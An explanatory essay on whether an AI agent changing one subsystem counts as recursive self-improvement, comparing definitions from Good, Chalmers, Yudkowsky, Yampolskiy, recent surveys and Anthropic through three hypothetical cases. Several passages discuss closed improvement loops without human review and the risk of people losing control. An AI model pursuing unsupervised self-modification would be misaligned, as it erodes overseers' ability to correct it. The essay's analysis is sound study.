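# Does changing a specialised subsystem count as recursive self-improvement in an artificial agent?

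## The question and the concepts it needs

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a still largely hypothetical process in which an AI system improves itself and thereby gets better at making further improvements to itself. The statistician I. J. Good gave the idea its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He expected that once very intelligent machines exist, they will design all later ones. An AI system that changes itself may well change one part at a time, such as its vision, its memory, or the tool through which it reads code, though discussions of RSI usually treat the machine as a single thing that gets smarter. Some of those changes might help the system make further improvements, while others might improve only one skill. How far AI systems could keep improving themselves depends a good deal on which changes help in this way.

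Three imaginary cases make this concrete.

In case A, a warehouse robot steers by camera. Its vision system turns images into a map of shelves, people and free floor, and the robot uses the map only to get around. The robot redesigns this vision system, tests the new version on recorded footage and installs it, and then hits fewer shelves than before.

In case B, a coding agent (an AI system that writes and edits software) reads files through a viewer, a small program that displays a hundred lines at a time. The agent's own code is stored in the same kind of files. The agent rewrites the viewer to display a whole function and every place that calls it, and from then on uses the new viewer to read its own code.

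In case C, an agent has a subsystem that takes a job, such as picking out speech in a noisy room, and designs a subsystem to do it. The agent redesigns this design subsystem.

Cases A and B have a precursor in *Sensory modality for code*, a post on the forum LessWrong. It starts with a vision system for robot soccer, which uses a single camera above the field, to introduce what a "sense" for code might be. A commenter thought such a sense would be useful mainly for self-improvement, since an AI could use it to understand the code its programmers wrote.

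### Agents, improvers and evaluators

In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) complain that researchers use the field's terms loosely, and they define some of them. Their agent is a system built on a language model that pursues a goal by observing, acting and observing the result, repeating this loop until it meets a stopping condition. The robot in case A need not contain a language model, so "agent" here has to cover any system that runs such a loop.

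A present-day agent is built around a base model, which is a trained neural network. An engineer who pastes a bug report into a language model and reads the single reply has used only a base model. If she puts the same model in a loop with a file viewer, a way of running tests and a store of notes, she has a coding agent. The viewer, like the one in case B, is part of the agent's scaffolding, along with the notes, the instructions and the control code. Many researchers call this scaffolding a harness. Both people and the agent can open and edit it, which is why Chen and colleagues regard changes to scaffolding as the most concrete form of an agent rewriting itself.

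A specialised subsystem, or module, is a part of an agent that handles one kind of information or task. The robot's vision is a module and also a sensory modality, meaning a subsystem that turns raw input (pixels) into features the rest of the agent can use (shelf, person, free floor).

The improver is the process that finds, makes and tests changes to the agent. In case B it might consist of the base model, the viewer and a set of tests. If a human engineer has to approve every edit, the improver includes her too, and the agent does only part of the work of improving itself. This is close to the normal situation, since nearly all the work in the survey by Chen and colleagues falls in a middle category where an automatic signal scores the changes while people audit the outcomes and control what gets deployed.

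That automatic signal comes from an evaluator, which is the test, score or judge that decides whether a change counts as better. For the robot, the evaluator is the recorded footage together with a rule for counting collisions. Any change an agent makes to its own parts is self-modification, but it is self-improvement only if it makes the agent better by some stated measure. That measure can be misleading. If the warehouse recorded all its footage at noon, the new vision system might do well on the footage but fail at dusk. The robot would then have improved itself as measured by the footage, but not in the view of the people who work the evening shift.

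### What makes something a part

We can only speak of changing "one part" of an agent if the agent has separate parts. A viewer in its own file is easy to identify as a part, but a skill somewhere inside a trained network is much harder to isolate. Psychologists have argued for decades over the same problem in the human mind.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor started that argument in 1983 by describing mental modules narrowly, as reflex-like devices. He later treated encapsulation as their most essential property. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* explains that an encapsulated system can use only its inputs and its own private store of information, not information held elsewhere in the mind. This requirement is too strict for artificial agents. A vision system that checked its camera image against the robot's memory of yesterday's shelf layout would not be encapsulated,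 but it would still be the robot's vision system in any ordinary sense.

Barrett and Kurzban (2006), in *Modularity in Cognition*, replaced Fodor's picture with functional specialisation. They define a module by the operations it performs on information, and they hold that it accepts only information in a form those operations can handle. By "form" they mean format and structure, not topic. For example, a system for judging the number of objects in view needs input that an earlier stage has split into distinct objects, and speech perception needs signals that the ear has converted from sound waves.

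This has a consequence for case A. Since format decides what gets in, a module can end up processing material that lies outside its original job. Barrett and Kurzban discuss reading, which is far too recent for humans to have evolved a module for it and which plausibly borrows the older machinery for recognising objects. By the same reasoning, nothing in the format of camera images ties the robot's vision to navigation. That the robot only steers by it is a fact about how the rest of the robot uses the output. If the robot one day points its camera at a wiring diagram of itself, case A starts to look like case B. (A system trained on nothing but shelves might make little of the diagram, of course.)

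The functional criterion also doesn't depend on where a subsystem is located. Barrett and Kurzban compare the brain to the inside of a stereo, where each wire has a function but the wires cross and overlap, so cutting out a three-inch square would not necessarily remove one function and spare the others.

Structural separation doesn't guarantee functional specialisation either, at least in small networks. In *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, Béna and Goodman (2021) built a network from two halves of 100 neurons each and showed each half its own handwritten digit. They trained the network to output one of the two digits, depending on whether the digits had the same parity (both odd or both even). Each half needed to learn only one bit about the other's digit, so the halves could have divided the work cleanly. Béna and Goodman then varied the share of possible connections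 between the halves, from one in each direction to all of them, and measured specialisation in three ways. On two measures, specialisation began to rise only when fewer than about 1% of the possible connections were present. On the third, it did not increase substantially until the share fell to around 11%. With more connections than that, the halves were still visibly separate in structure, but their functions overlapped.

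Those percentages come from a toy network and should not be applied to a large model, but a box in an architecture diagram is probably weak evidence of a specialised subsystem in a large model too. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) likewise reports that separating modules in the architecture does not guarantee that they take on meaningful roles. It obtains specialisation by making groups of neurons compete for inputs during training. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) describes research on finding specialised regions inside existing networks as being at an early stage.

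When an agent swaps its viewer, it is fairly clear which part has changed. Retraining "its vision" inside a base model may also change a good deal else. This dependence between subsystems, where changing one alters how well the others work, is called entanglement.

Pietraszewski and Wertz (2021), in *Why Evolutionary Psychology Should Abandon Modularity*, blame the word "module" for much of the confusion in psychology, because Fodor's side used it for whatever lies outside the control of a central self, while evolutionary psychologists used it for mechanisms with inputs and outputs. A specialised subsystem is a module only in the second sense.

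### Good's argument and the assumption inside it

In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) quotes the famous passage from Good's article and rebuilds it as a formal argument, outlined below.

1. Let an ultraintelligent machine be one that far surpasses every human at all intellectual activities.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than humans can.
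4. Those machines could design better ones again, and so on, which gives an "intelligence explosion".

Design ability enters at step 1, through the word "all". Good defines the machine as one that designs machines well, and offers no argument that a very clever machine would do so. This definition is legitimate for a machine that beats everyone at everything, but it doesn't help with a machine that has improved at one thing, such as a robot that navigates better but has not become better at designing robots.

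Step 4 needs a further assumption, because each new machine must be a better designer than its maker. Chalmers calls this assumption the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He considers it the most crucial assumption in the argument and the most promising one to challenge. Intelligence might have a ceiling, more intelligent systems might not be better designers, or returns might diminish, so that a 10% gain in one generation yields 5% in the next and 2.5% in the one after.

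In that last case, every generation improves on its parent, without end, yet the gains compound to only about 21%. The loop gain is the proportional gain in design ability that one unit of gain produces in the next round, and here it is one half. A process can therefore be recursive in the full sense and still produce very little total improvement.

Chalmers also gives a version that does not rely on general intelligence, which suits the question about parts much better. It requires a self-amplifying capacity, G, meaning that an increase in G brings a proportionate or greater increase in the ability to create systems with G. People must also be able to create systems with more G than they have, and some capacity they care about, H, must rise when G rises enough. In his example, G is programming ability and H is some specific reasoning ability. He notes that many or most of the capacities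 people care about are not self-amplifying and would explode only to the extent that they correlate with one that is.

On this version, one can ask which capacity any given change improved. Navigation does not look like a G. Reading one's own code looks like an ingredient of programming ability, and designing subsystems looks close to being a G itself. Chalmers allows that a system far below human level could in principle start the sequence if it had the capacity to improve itself, though he did not think it obvious that such systems would exist.

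### Two questions inside one

Good's machine designs other machines. His argument works just as well if the machine never changes its own code, so the feedback he describes does not require a "self" that gets improved. The words "self" and "recursive" therefore need separate tests. A change to one subsystem is self-improvement only if the subsystem belongs to the agent, and it is recursive only if it makes the next change easier, better or more likely.

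An agent can easily meet one condition without the other. A robot that fits itself with quieter wheels has changed a part of itself, but the change doesn't help with any later redesign. If a coding agent speeds up a public testing program that it and thousands of human programmers use, its own next change becomes easier, but most people would not call the program part of the agent.

It is hard to say whether a part belongs to an agent, partly because of how people talk about minds. Pietraszewski and Wertz point out that in everyday psychology a person consults her memory and uses strategies, as if these were separate from her. In a description of mechanisms, no central self does the consulting, and memory is one mechanism among others. The viewer in case B can likewise be described both as a tool the agent uses and as a stage in the process by which the agent reads anything. Definitions also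 differ on whether building a successor counts as recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) applies the term to a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, while rival definitions require a system to modify itself. Anthropic says it has not reached the stage it describes.

A change can help the next one in several ways. It can reduce the time or computation the next change takes, increase the gain that change brings, or raise the improver's chance of finding a change that the evaluator accepts. Suppose that one in twenty of the coding agent's edits to itself passes its tests, and that with the new viewer one in ten does. The agent then needs ten attempts per accepted change, on average, instead of twenty. Only edits to the agent itself count, however. A viewer that works very well for web pages could satisfy customers without helping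 the agent read its own code.

The three cases differ on these two points. The robot's vision is part of the robot on almost any account, but better steering does not seem to help with the next redesign. The answer could change if the new vision system needs half the computation and the robot uses the savings for further design work, because some of the gain would then contribute to later redesigns. A clearer view of its own code plausibly helps the coding agent make its next edit, if reading the code was what held it back, but someone could reasonably object that a viewer is a tool and not part of the agent.

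Case C looks like the strongest candidate on both counts. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, expected improvements to a module that creates modules to have "a disproportionate effect". But a design subsystem that has become better at designing vision systems and memory stores may be no better at designing design subsystems. In that case, every later redesign of those parts benefits from the one improvement, but the gains don't compound.

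## Definitions and what they say about a change to one subsystem

Whether cases A, B and C count as recursive self-improvement depends on the definition. The criterion may be whether the improver itself gets better, which part of the agent changes, or how much of the work people still do. A change to one subsystem can meet one definition but not another, even when the same person wrote both.

### Whether the improver gets better

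Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, divides a process of improvement into an improver and a "content base", the material the improver works on. In what he calls weak self-improvement, the improver stays roughly constant and stands outside the content base. Gains can still build on each other, but only inside the content base. In human culture, one of his examples, knowledge makes further knowledge easier to acquire, so culture has grown exponentially while human brains have hardly changed. In strong self-improvement, gains in the content base feed back directly into the improver's intelligence. Yudkowsky thought no known process had ever worked this way.

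In case A, the robot contains both the improver, which is the process that designs and tests vision systems, and the content base, which is the vision system itself. Better vision helps the robot steer but doesn't improve the design process, so the change is not strong self-improvement. It might not be weak self-improvement either, because that also requires gains that build on each other. If the features the robot learned for shelves made it easier to build a detector for people, gains would accumulate even though the designer stayed the same, as they do in human culture.

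In case B, the coding agent edits the viewer it uses to read files, so improving the viewer improves the improver. This has the form of strong self-improvement, but Yudkowsky wrote of feedback on the improver's intelligence, and a better viewer does not make the base model more intelligent. One could answer that the improver is the whole system of model, viewer and tests, which now finds edits it used to miss. In case C, the feedback is strong only if the design subsystem can also redesign itself, because otherwise the improver gets better once and then stays the same.

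Yudkowsky expected little from the first such changes. He reasoned that an AI that had become more intelligent might improve a component a second time, but that this second round would not necessarily make a third possible. He also thought the second round would probably be small compared with what human programmers contributed, as long as the AI had reworked only a few small components of itself (he called this reworking self-encapsulation).

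His example of improvement without self-improvement is the optimising compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions and adjusts them to run faster. He wrote that it may make many improvements, but "they are not self-improvements, and they are not design improvements". The compiler changes the instructions without changing the program they carry out.

A compiler is itself a program, though, so someone can run it on its own source code. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Recursive Self-Improvement*, expected this to give a single speed boost of perhaps 50%, and nothing afterwards. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, put the gain at perhaps 20% from the first pass and 3% from the second, falling to zero after a few more. Both sets of figures are illustrations, not measurements. Yudkowsky's explanation is that such a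 program has a limited number of opportunities for improvement. The faster compiler applies the same tricks as before, only sooner. Similarly, the new viewer in case B might expose a batch of clumsy code for the agent to fix, then contribute little more.

In the 2002 work, Yudkowsky also set out stages, or "epochs", that run from sparse through continuous to recursive self-improvement:

1. The AI applies a few rigid routines wherever they fit, and then has nothing left to do. The optimising compiler belongs here.
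2. The AI searches for improvements. More computing power sometimes yields more of them, but the cost rises exponentially for a linear gain, and the search can only ever reach certain kinds of improvement.
3. The AI programs well enough to see many possible improvements at any time, though perhaps minor ones, and it usually doesn't run out before its programmers upgrade it. Only the programmers' upgrades open up new regions of the space of designs.
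4. The AI's own improvements sometimes make it smarter or more creative, enough to open up such a region without the programmers.

On this scale, the coding agent is still at the stage of continuous improvement if its new viewer only helps it find fifty more edits of a familiar sort. The change looks recursive if seeing every caller of a function lets the agent devise a reorganisation it could not have devised before. The viewer's design doesn't determine which will happen.

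Yudkowsky proposed another scale, which measures how much of the progress comes from the AI and how much from people. At an early point on this scale, the AI understands a handful of its components and can improve them. He thought these improvements would serve only as a measure of progress and would not noticeably speed up the project. So redesigning a single part could meet the definition of strong self-improvement while contributing almost nothing to the project.

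Yampolskiy sorts software into three categories. He defines self-modification as change without improvement, as when a computer virus rewrites its own code to escape detection. Self-improvement covers tuning and adaptation, such as a genetic algorithm that adjusts a program's settings against a known score. He expects its returns to diminish quickly once the easy gains are gone. Recursive self-improvement requires a system that "gets better at getting better", so each new version is better than the original at optimising later versions.

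Case A fits the middle category well. Yampolskiy includes in that category a situation he credits to Yudkowsky, in which one component optimises another. In Case A, the robot's design process optimises its vision.

Yampolskiy also excludes added hardware. A system that buys more memory or a higher-resolution sensor performs better, but in his view it has not become better at improving itself. To qualify, it would have to engineer a faster type of memory, for example. This exclusion seems too broad when the agent earned or freed the extra computing power through an earlier improvement, because that improvement sped up the later ones.

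Yampolskiy adds a condition about the size of improvements. He writes that a true RSI system is theorised to escape diminishing returns and make ever more substantial improvements, which would exclude Chalmers's example of halving gains. But Yampolskiy also classifies RSI software by how many improvements it can achieve, and the most trivial kind makes one fundamental improvement and then no more. The two passages are hard to reconcile. When deciding whether a change to one subsystem counts, it's probably better to leave the size of the improvements out of the definition and investigate it separately.

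### Which algorithms change

Yudkowsky's 2008 post takes another route. It divides the causes behind any piece of problem-solving into five levels:

- The object level is the specific problem, such as building a bridge.
- Knowledge is what the builder knows that bears on it, such as how gravity works.
- Metaknowledge is knowledge about how to discover things, such as science or mathematics.
- The cognitive level consists of the algorithms that do the thinking and perceiving. In people this is neural circuitry, which is mostly opaque to its owner.
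- The metacognitive level is whatever built that circuitry. For people it is natural selection, and for an AI it is the programmers, or at some point the AI itself.

If someone asks a capable AI for a chess program, the AI uses its knowledge and cognitive algorithms to write one, and nothing in the AI changes. If someone asks it for a better algorithm than X for storing and retrieving memories, and the AI stores its own memories with X, it can install the new algorithm in itself. Its object-level work and the process that shapes its mind are then the same activity, which is what Yudkowsky means by recursion. His follow-up post, *Hard Takeoff*, defines recursive self-improvement as "an AI rewriting its own cognitive algorithms".

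So his example of recursion is a change to one specialised subsystem. The change is recursive because the AI uses its memory for nearly everything else it does, including the programming that produced the new algorithm. A store that held only the delivery addresses of a warehouse's customers would also be a memory, but rewriting it would not help the AI with the next rewrite.

Applied literally, this definition reverses the earlier verdicts. Case A counts, because the robot redesigns its own vision and the visual cortex is one of Yudkowsky's examples of the cognitive level. Case B becomes doubtful, because the viewer is an ordinary program and the base model's algorithms stay the same. One could class the viewer with science or farming, as an aid to a mind that does not itself change. These verdicts seem backwards if the term is meant to pick out changes that help produce further changes.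 The mismatch probably arises because Yudkowsky had in mind a general intelligence, in which any cognitive algorithm eventually contributes to design work. The robot's vision does not contribute to design work as long as the robot uses it only to steer.

EURISKO, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built in the early 1980s, comes fairly close to case C. It represented its own problem-solving rules as objects it could edit, including rules for editing rules. By Yudkowsky's account, some of those rules improved noticeably and made a few further changes to themselves before the process stalled. He still counts this as recursion. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, add that EURISKO depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the results and removed unproductive rules by hand. A person was therefore still supplying much of the evaluator.

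### Definitions for present-day agents

The older definitions concern hypothetical minds. Researchers who survey actual agents have needed criteria that apply to hundreds of existing systems, and most of these criteria concern which part of the agent changes.

Ren and colleagues describe an agent as a pair (θ, Σ), where θ is the base model's parameters and Σ is the scaffolding, made up of prompts, memory, tools and control logic. An agent improves itself when its own running produces a signal, such as a test result or a proposed edit, and an update rule uses that signal to make a change to θ or Σ that outlasts the current task. If the coding agent improvises a better way of displaying files, it has improved itself in this sense if it saves the new viewer, but has only adapted if the viewer is lost at the end of the session.

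They also distinguish skills by what they act on. An object-level skill acts on the task or the world, such as a learned routine for collecting wood in a game. A meta-level skill acts on the agent's own configuration, for instance by writing a new tool or patching the scaffolding. If the agent improves a meta-level skill, the improver develops along with the system it improves. Cases A and C differ in this way, since the robot's vision in case A acts on the warehouse, while the design subsystem in case C acts on the agent.

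Their account is less settled about ordinary learning. In their history of the field, they describe the checkers program that Arthur Samuel published in 1959 as an advanced learning system but not a fully self-improving one, because its learning algorithm stayed fixed. They write that "true" self-improvement requires a system to inspect and rewrite its own logic or learning algorithms. Their formal definition is looser, and a present-day agent that played checkers against itself and trained on the results would satisfy it even if its learning rule never changed.

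Chen and colleagues classify systems by what improves and by how closed the loop is. The part that improves can be the agent's behaviour in deployment (which includes its scaffolding), its policy through training, its evaluator, or the process of AI research. How closed the loop is depends on whether people review each change, audit the results of an automatic signal, or play no part. The robot in case A tests and installs its own vision system, so its loop is closed. The loop in case B would stay open if an engineer approved each edit to the viewer.

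The survey mainly distinguishes bounded self-refinement, which improves a system against a fixed, external evaluator, from open-ended RSI, which also changes the criteria or machinery of improvement and has no fixed external anchor. The robot's self-improvement is bounded even though no person is involved, because the recorded footage and the rule for counting collisions stay the same. Case C is harder to classify because a design subsystem is part of the machinery of improvement, but if the agent judges each new version on the same recordings of speech in noisy rooms, it still has an external anchor. An agent might therefore become much better at designing its own parts and still count as bounded.

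Chen and colleagues acknowledge a gap in this scheme. A single system that improves its outputs, then its evaluator and then its research method occupies three places in their grid, but the grid does not show that these were steps in one development. This matters for whether changing one subsystem counts as recursive self-improvement, because recursion is a relation between one change and the next, which sorting changes by the component they affect cannot capture.

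A definition from October 2026 does include the next change. For Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas*, an agent performs RSI when it modifies itself, keeps the changes, and uses the updated system both for later tasks and for further self-modification. They write one round of this as

U(Aₜ; D) → Aₜ₊₁

where Aₜ is the agent's configuration in round t, D lists the design choices behind the method, and U is the update. U has three steps: generate a candidate change, get feedback on it, and decide what to retain. The retained configuration then generates the candidates in the next round.

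The definition does not require later changes to be better than earlier ones, or easier to make. Zhou and colleagues say that an improvement might make a system better at producing further improvements, but they describe this as the appeal of RSI, not as a condition for it. The methods they list under RSI include A-MEM, which organises an agent's records into linked notes and revises the links as new records come in, and methods in which a separate "teacher" system works out the changes. The robot in case A would qualify once it went on to a second redesign, even if its new eyes played no part in the work, because the updated robot would be doing the redesigning.

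At the other extreme, Anthropic's definition requires a system that builds its successors fully autonomously. Anthropic divides the history of its own work into stages, starting with people writing all the code, then moving through chatbots and coding agents to present agents that run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. The last stage, "closing the loop", has no date. Under this definition, a change to one subsystem cannot count by itself, however much it helps with later changes, because the system has to build a whole successor.

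Paraphrasing can also easily loosen a definition's requirement for autonomy. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) quotes Anthropic on each version of Claude building the next "without human involvement", while Scientific American paraphrased the idea as systems building their successors "with little human input". A company in which one person approved every training run might satisfy the magazine's wording but not Anthropic's.

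### The verdicts side by side

Each agent in the table is assumed to make the change itself, keep it, and leave its evaluator unchanged. Ren et al. and Zhou et al. wrote their definitions for agents built on language models, so applying them to the robot goes slightly beyond their original scope.

| Definition | A: robot's vision | B: code viewer | C: design subsystem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2002: strong self-improvement | No. Better steering does not feed back on the design process. | Probably. The agent reads its own code through the viewer, though the base model is no cleverer. | Yes, if the subsystem can redesign itself. Otherwise the improver gains once and stays constant. |
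| Yudkowsky, 2008: an AI rewriting its own cognitive algorithms | Yes, taken literally. Vision is a cognitive algorithm. | Doubtful. The viewer may be only an aid to an unchanged mind. | Yes. The agent rewrites the algorithm it designs with. |
| Yampolskiy: RSI | No. One component optimises a different one. | Not on its own. It may help with later edits, but it brings no fundamentally new algorithm. | Yes, if each version is better at optimising the next. |
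| Ren and colleagues: self-improvement | Yes. The change lasts and comes from the robot's own tests. | Yes. The agent edits its own scaffolding. | Yes, and the improver changes too. |
| Chen and colleagues: open-ended RSI | No. The footage and the scoring rule are fixed. | No. The tests are fixed. | No, unless the agent also replaces its fixed test. |
| Zhou and colleagues: RSI | Yes, once the updated robot makes another change. | Yes, once the agent makes another edit with the viewer in place. | Yes, once the new subsystem takes part in another redesign. |
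| Anthropic: RSI | No. The robot builds no successor. | No. The agent edits one tool. | No. It designs parts, not a complete successor. |

Much of the disagreement is about how to define RSI rather than about the three agents. Two people may agree on every fact about a coding agent that edits its tools, yet one says that it has achieved RSI and the other says that RSI does not exist yet.

### Strict and loose readings

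A strict definition of RSI excludes nearly everything built so far. Yampolskiy wrote in 2015 that no working RSI software was known, and Anthropic says it is not there yet. Even the paper on STOP, a program that rewrites its own improving code, does not call it full RSI, because the underlying language model did not change. A definition with no instances is fine for a hypothetical process, but it can also hide partial feedback. In one future Anthropic describes, AI companies see "compounding efficiency gains" while people continue to set research directions and judge the results, and a company of 100 people might do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. That would be an enormous effect of AI on AI development, but it would fall outside Anthropic's definition of RSI.

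Defenders of the strict reading can reply that human involvement is what matters, because people who still choose the problems and judge the results can limit the pace or stop. Anthropic says it worries that systems which fully build their own successors might increase the risk of people losing control. Given that worry, the natural place to draw the line is where people are no longer involved. Yampolskiy offers another reason when he discusses the mixed case, in which scientists build better AI with improving software tools. He calls this indirect recursive improvement, but says one can't really speak of self-improvement because the scientists themselves remain unenhanced.

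The loose reading, by contrast, is too broad. A person who writes a lesson in a notebook and rereads it before writing the next one has retained a change and used it to make another. A blacksmith who uses a hammer to forge a better one has done the same, if the hammer counts as part of the blacksmith. If these count as RSI, people have practised it for thousands of years, and the term doesn't identify anything new about AI.

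In 2008, people told Yudkowsky that humanity was already improving itself recursively. He answered that inventing agriculture, and using the food to support more inventors, differs from rewriting one's own source code, and that people have to accept this difference before they can argue about whether the two would have similar results. He thought people miss the difference because they can't observe their own brain algorithms. They see their knowledge grow and credit it for their progress, but to see the brain's circuitry vary, he said, they basically have to look at a chimpanzee.

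The economist Robin Hanson was not persuaded by Yudkowsky's post. He pointed out in a reply that one can describe almost any new thing as either unprecedented or another example of something familiar, depending on which abstractions one emphasises. Growth through one channel had opened up further channels for growth before, and he thought the useful question was how closely an AI changing its own architecture resembles those earlier cases. Yudkowsky replied that an abstraction too coarse to represent the new feedback loop cannot be used to argue that old trends will continue, and he compared such an argument to extrapolating a bird's flight beyond the atmosphere.

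Both points apply to the viewer in case B. It has many precedents if we describe it as a tool that helps a programmer, since programmers have long used their editors to write better ones, but it sounds new if we describe it as part of an agent rewriting how it perceives its own code. Hanson is right that neither description predicts how much the viewer will help. But Yudkowsky is right that a useful definition has to take into account whether a change feeds back into the process that made it. The definition by Zhou and colleagues does this only weakly, since it doesn't require the new part to do any of the later work.

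An advantage of the loose reading is that anyone can apply it when the change happens, by checking whether the agent saved its new viewer and went on to edit itself again. To learn whether the viewer made those later edits better, the agent's developers have to wait until the edits are made and then run a comparison. The loose reading also excludes some changes. Under the definition by Ren and colleagues, notes that vanish with the session don't count, and neither does an update that a vendor wrote and installed without any signal from the agent's own operation.

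The plain effect-based definition falls between these readings. Its only test is whether a change helps the agent improve itself further, which can be true to different degrees. The notebook would count if it made its owner better at learning, though its loop gain is probably small. This seems a more sensible answer than a flat yes or no.

Applying it to case B requires an experiment. The agent's developers could run two copies with the same base model, tests and computing budget, one with the old viewer and one with the new. Both copies would try to improve their own code, and the developers would count the changes that pass the tests. If the copy with the new viewer produced more passing changes, that would be evidence that the viewer helps with the next round. To find out whether the gains continue, the developers would have to let both copies keep their changes and repeat the experiment.

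## Thought experiments about new senses and the line between subsystem and tool

The new viewer in case B rearranges text, but the agent still reads the text as before. A more ambitious change would give the agent a new sense, so that it perceived what code does about as directly as people perceive a chair. Yudkowsky proposed such a sense in 2000 and called it a codic cortex, by analogy with the visual cortex. He had no design for one, so his case for it is a thought experiment.

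### A sense for program code

In *What is a codic cortex?*, Yudkowsky (2000) starts from how people read programs. A programmer reading code that plays tic-tac-toe works out line by line what it would do, and from this builds an argument that the whole program plays the game. Unless the program is very small, she loses track of how the lines relate to the larger structure. She then reasons about what the code ought to do, and may not notice where it does something else.

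An agent with a codic sense would take in all the code at once, up to the limits of its working memory, along with the code's features at several levels. A low-level feature might be a missing check for null pointers. (A pointer holds the address of some data, and a program that follows a pointer with no address in it will usually crash.) At a higher level, the agent might perceive that a program is modular or even elegant. The codic cortex perceives code but doesn't write it, and its perceptions don't include what the code is for. Yudkowsky compares them to seeing a knife, where we perceive the sharp edge first and think about its uses afterwards.

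He worried that a check for null pointers was still too rigid to be a real perception. He suggested instead running each line on perhaps a hundred typical or special inputs and a thousand random ones, to get a statistical picture of what the line does.

His 2002 work also explains what a sense should detect, drawing on the psychologist Roger Shepard's research into colour vision. Natural surfaces differ in how they reflect light along roughly five to seven dimensions, so the three kinds of colour receptor in the human eye are too few to tell all surfaces apart. Natural lighting, however, varies along only three dimensions: its brightness, whether it comes from direct sun or from the sky, and a shift between red and green that depends on the sun's height and the moisture in the air. Three kinds of receptor are just enough to correct for the lighting, so a shirt looks the same colour at noon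 and at sunset. Yudkowsky concludes that senses are for detecting invariants, the things that stay the same while the input changes.

He illustrates this with two programs for the Fibonacci sequence (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8...), in which each number after the first two is the sum of the two before it. A recursive program finds the thirtieth number by calling itself to find the twenty-ninth and the twenty-eighth, and each of those calls does the same until the program reaches the ones at the start. An iterative program keeps only the latest two numbers and adds them repeatedly. The two programs look quite different as text, so a codic sense would have to extract features that let the agent see them as "the same piece of code", just as someone who tips a chess pawn still sees the same pawn.

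A person who recognises a pawn still sees the angle it is viewed from, and the codic sense would need to keep similar detail about programs. The simple recursive program makes about 1.7 million calls to find the thirtieth Fibonacci number, while the iterative one needs 28 additions. An agent that wants to speed up its own code has to perceive both that the two programs give the same answers and that one wastes a lot of computation. If the sense kept only the answers, the agent would miss the improvement it was looking for.

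Yudkowsky didn't want the codic sense to work on every program. Beyond the rods and cones, human vision relies on regularities in images of the natural world, and it can do little with random pixels. He thought features that worked equally well on all possible code would probably be the wrong ones. Computability theory supports this view, since no algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they compute the same function. A codic sense would have to exploit patterns in the code it usually processes, so it would sometimes misread unusual code.

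People have no sense for code, so they program by abstract reasoning with help from compilers. Yudkowsky took the fragility of software as a sign of how awkward this is for them. He thought that even a mind "with relatively primitive general intelligence" might program better than people if it had a codic sense. A child can catch a ball without knowing any mechanics because her vision and motor system do the hard part, and a codic sense might do the same for programming. If an agent used this sense to improve its own code, the changes would feed back into its ability to improve itself, which is the defining feature of strong self-improvement.

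This argument has two weak points. First, software is also fragile for other reasons, some of which Yudkowsky gives himself. Flipping one random bit in a running program does far more damage than a similar disturbance in a neural network, partly because of how computer chips work. Second, seeing code is only the beginning of programming. By Yudkowsky's own account, the agent must form concepts about what it sees before it can imagine new code that fits a purpose. A codic sense could make up for modest intelligence only to the extent that programming is hard because people lose track of the code. If the main difficulty is deciding what to build, the sense would help much less.

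### From pixels to objects, and from code to functions

*Sensory modality for code* uses its robot-soccer example to work out what such a sense would have to do. The post doesn't count the camera's raw signal as a sense yet, because it isn't integrated with the rest of the AI. To see the game, the AI's program has to:

1. find unusual pixels quickly;
2. find shapes of a single colour;
3. combine these shapes into physical objects, using what the tops of the robots look like;
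4. convert positions in the picture into positions on the field;
5. compare the result with earlier positions and movements, to track each object and tell which is which.

This turns a large image into a short list of robots and their locations. The post describes it as a translation from the language of images into the language the AI thinks in. It would be a terrible way to compress the image, since it loses details such as the robots' texture, but the AI has no need to think about texture.

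For code, the post suggests nested black boxes. The program would find a group of lines and replace it with a box that records what the group does and what it connects to, then do the same with groups of boxes. Ideally, both Fibonacci programs would end up as a box labelled "returns the nth Fibonacci number". The post leaves open the problem of how to produce the label. Shortening a piece of code is easy enough, but the label has to describe what the code does, without describing how it is written, well enough that the AI could in principle rewrite the program from the label alone.

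The soccer system avoids this problem because its designers had seen the robots and knew what was on the field, so they could write step 3. Nobody can give the designer of a codic sense a similar list of everything that code might do.

In one respect, a sense for code is easier to build than vision. Eyes receive only light, and much of the visual system works to reconstruct the solid objects that reflected it. Code can reach the agent exactly as it is, with no reconstruction needed. Even so, Yudkowsky ranked code as the hardest to build of three senses that a primitive AI might start with, after a sense for billiard balls and one for the board game Go.

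Yudkowsky also wanted the sense to run in reverse. In his theory, each feature detector has a matching "feature controller" that can produce the feature in the agent's imagination, so the agent could picture code with a certain property before writing it. He thought the feedback connections in the human visual system fit this idea, though he acknowledged that such controllers are only consistent with neuroscience, not an established part of it. The soccer pipeline has no equivalent of these controllers.

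### Why a spreadsheet is not a sense

Many existing programs handle specialised information well, and Yudkowsky worried that people would start calling all of them senses. He denied that a spreadsheet is a "budgetary cortex", or that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had a sense for chess. He also excluded compilers and decompilers (programs that turn machine instructions back into readable code). They might share some features with a codic cortex, but a video game also does some of the same things as a visual cortex without being one.

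Yudkowsky's criterion is that a sense belongs to a larger system, where it supports the formation of concepts and eventually introspection. A spreadsheet represents budgets very well but does neither. Deep Blue examined individual chess positions but, as Yudkowsky understood its design, extracted no features from the search tree as a whole, so it would not have detected a pattern that recurred across thousands of positions. On this view, Kasparov sees the board with an ordinary visual cortex, not a chess cortex, and has formed very powerful concepts about what he sees.

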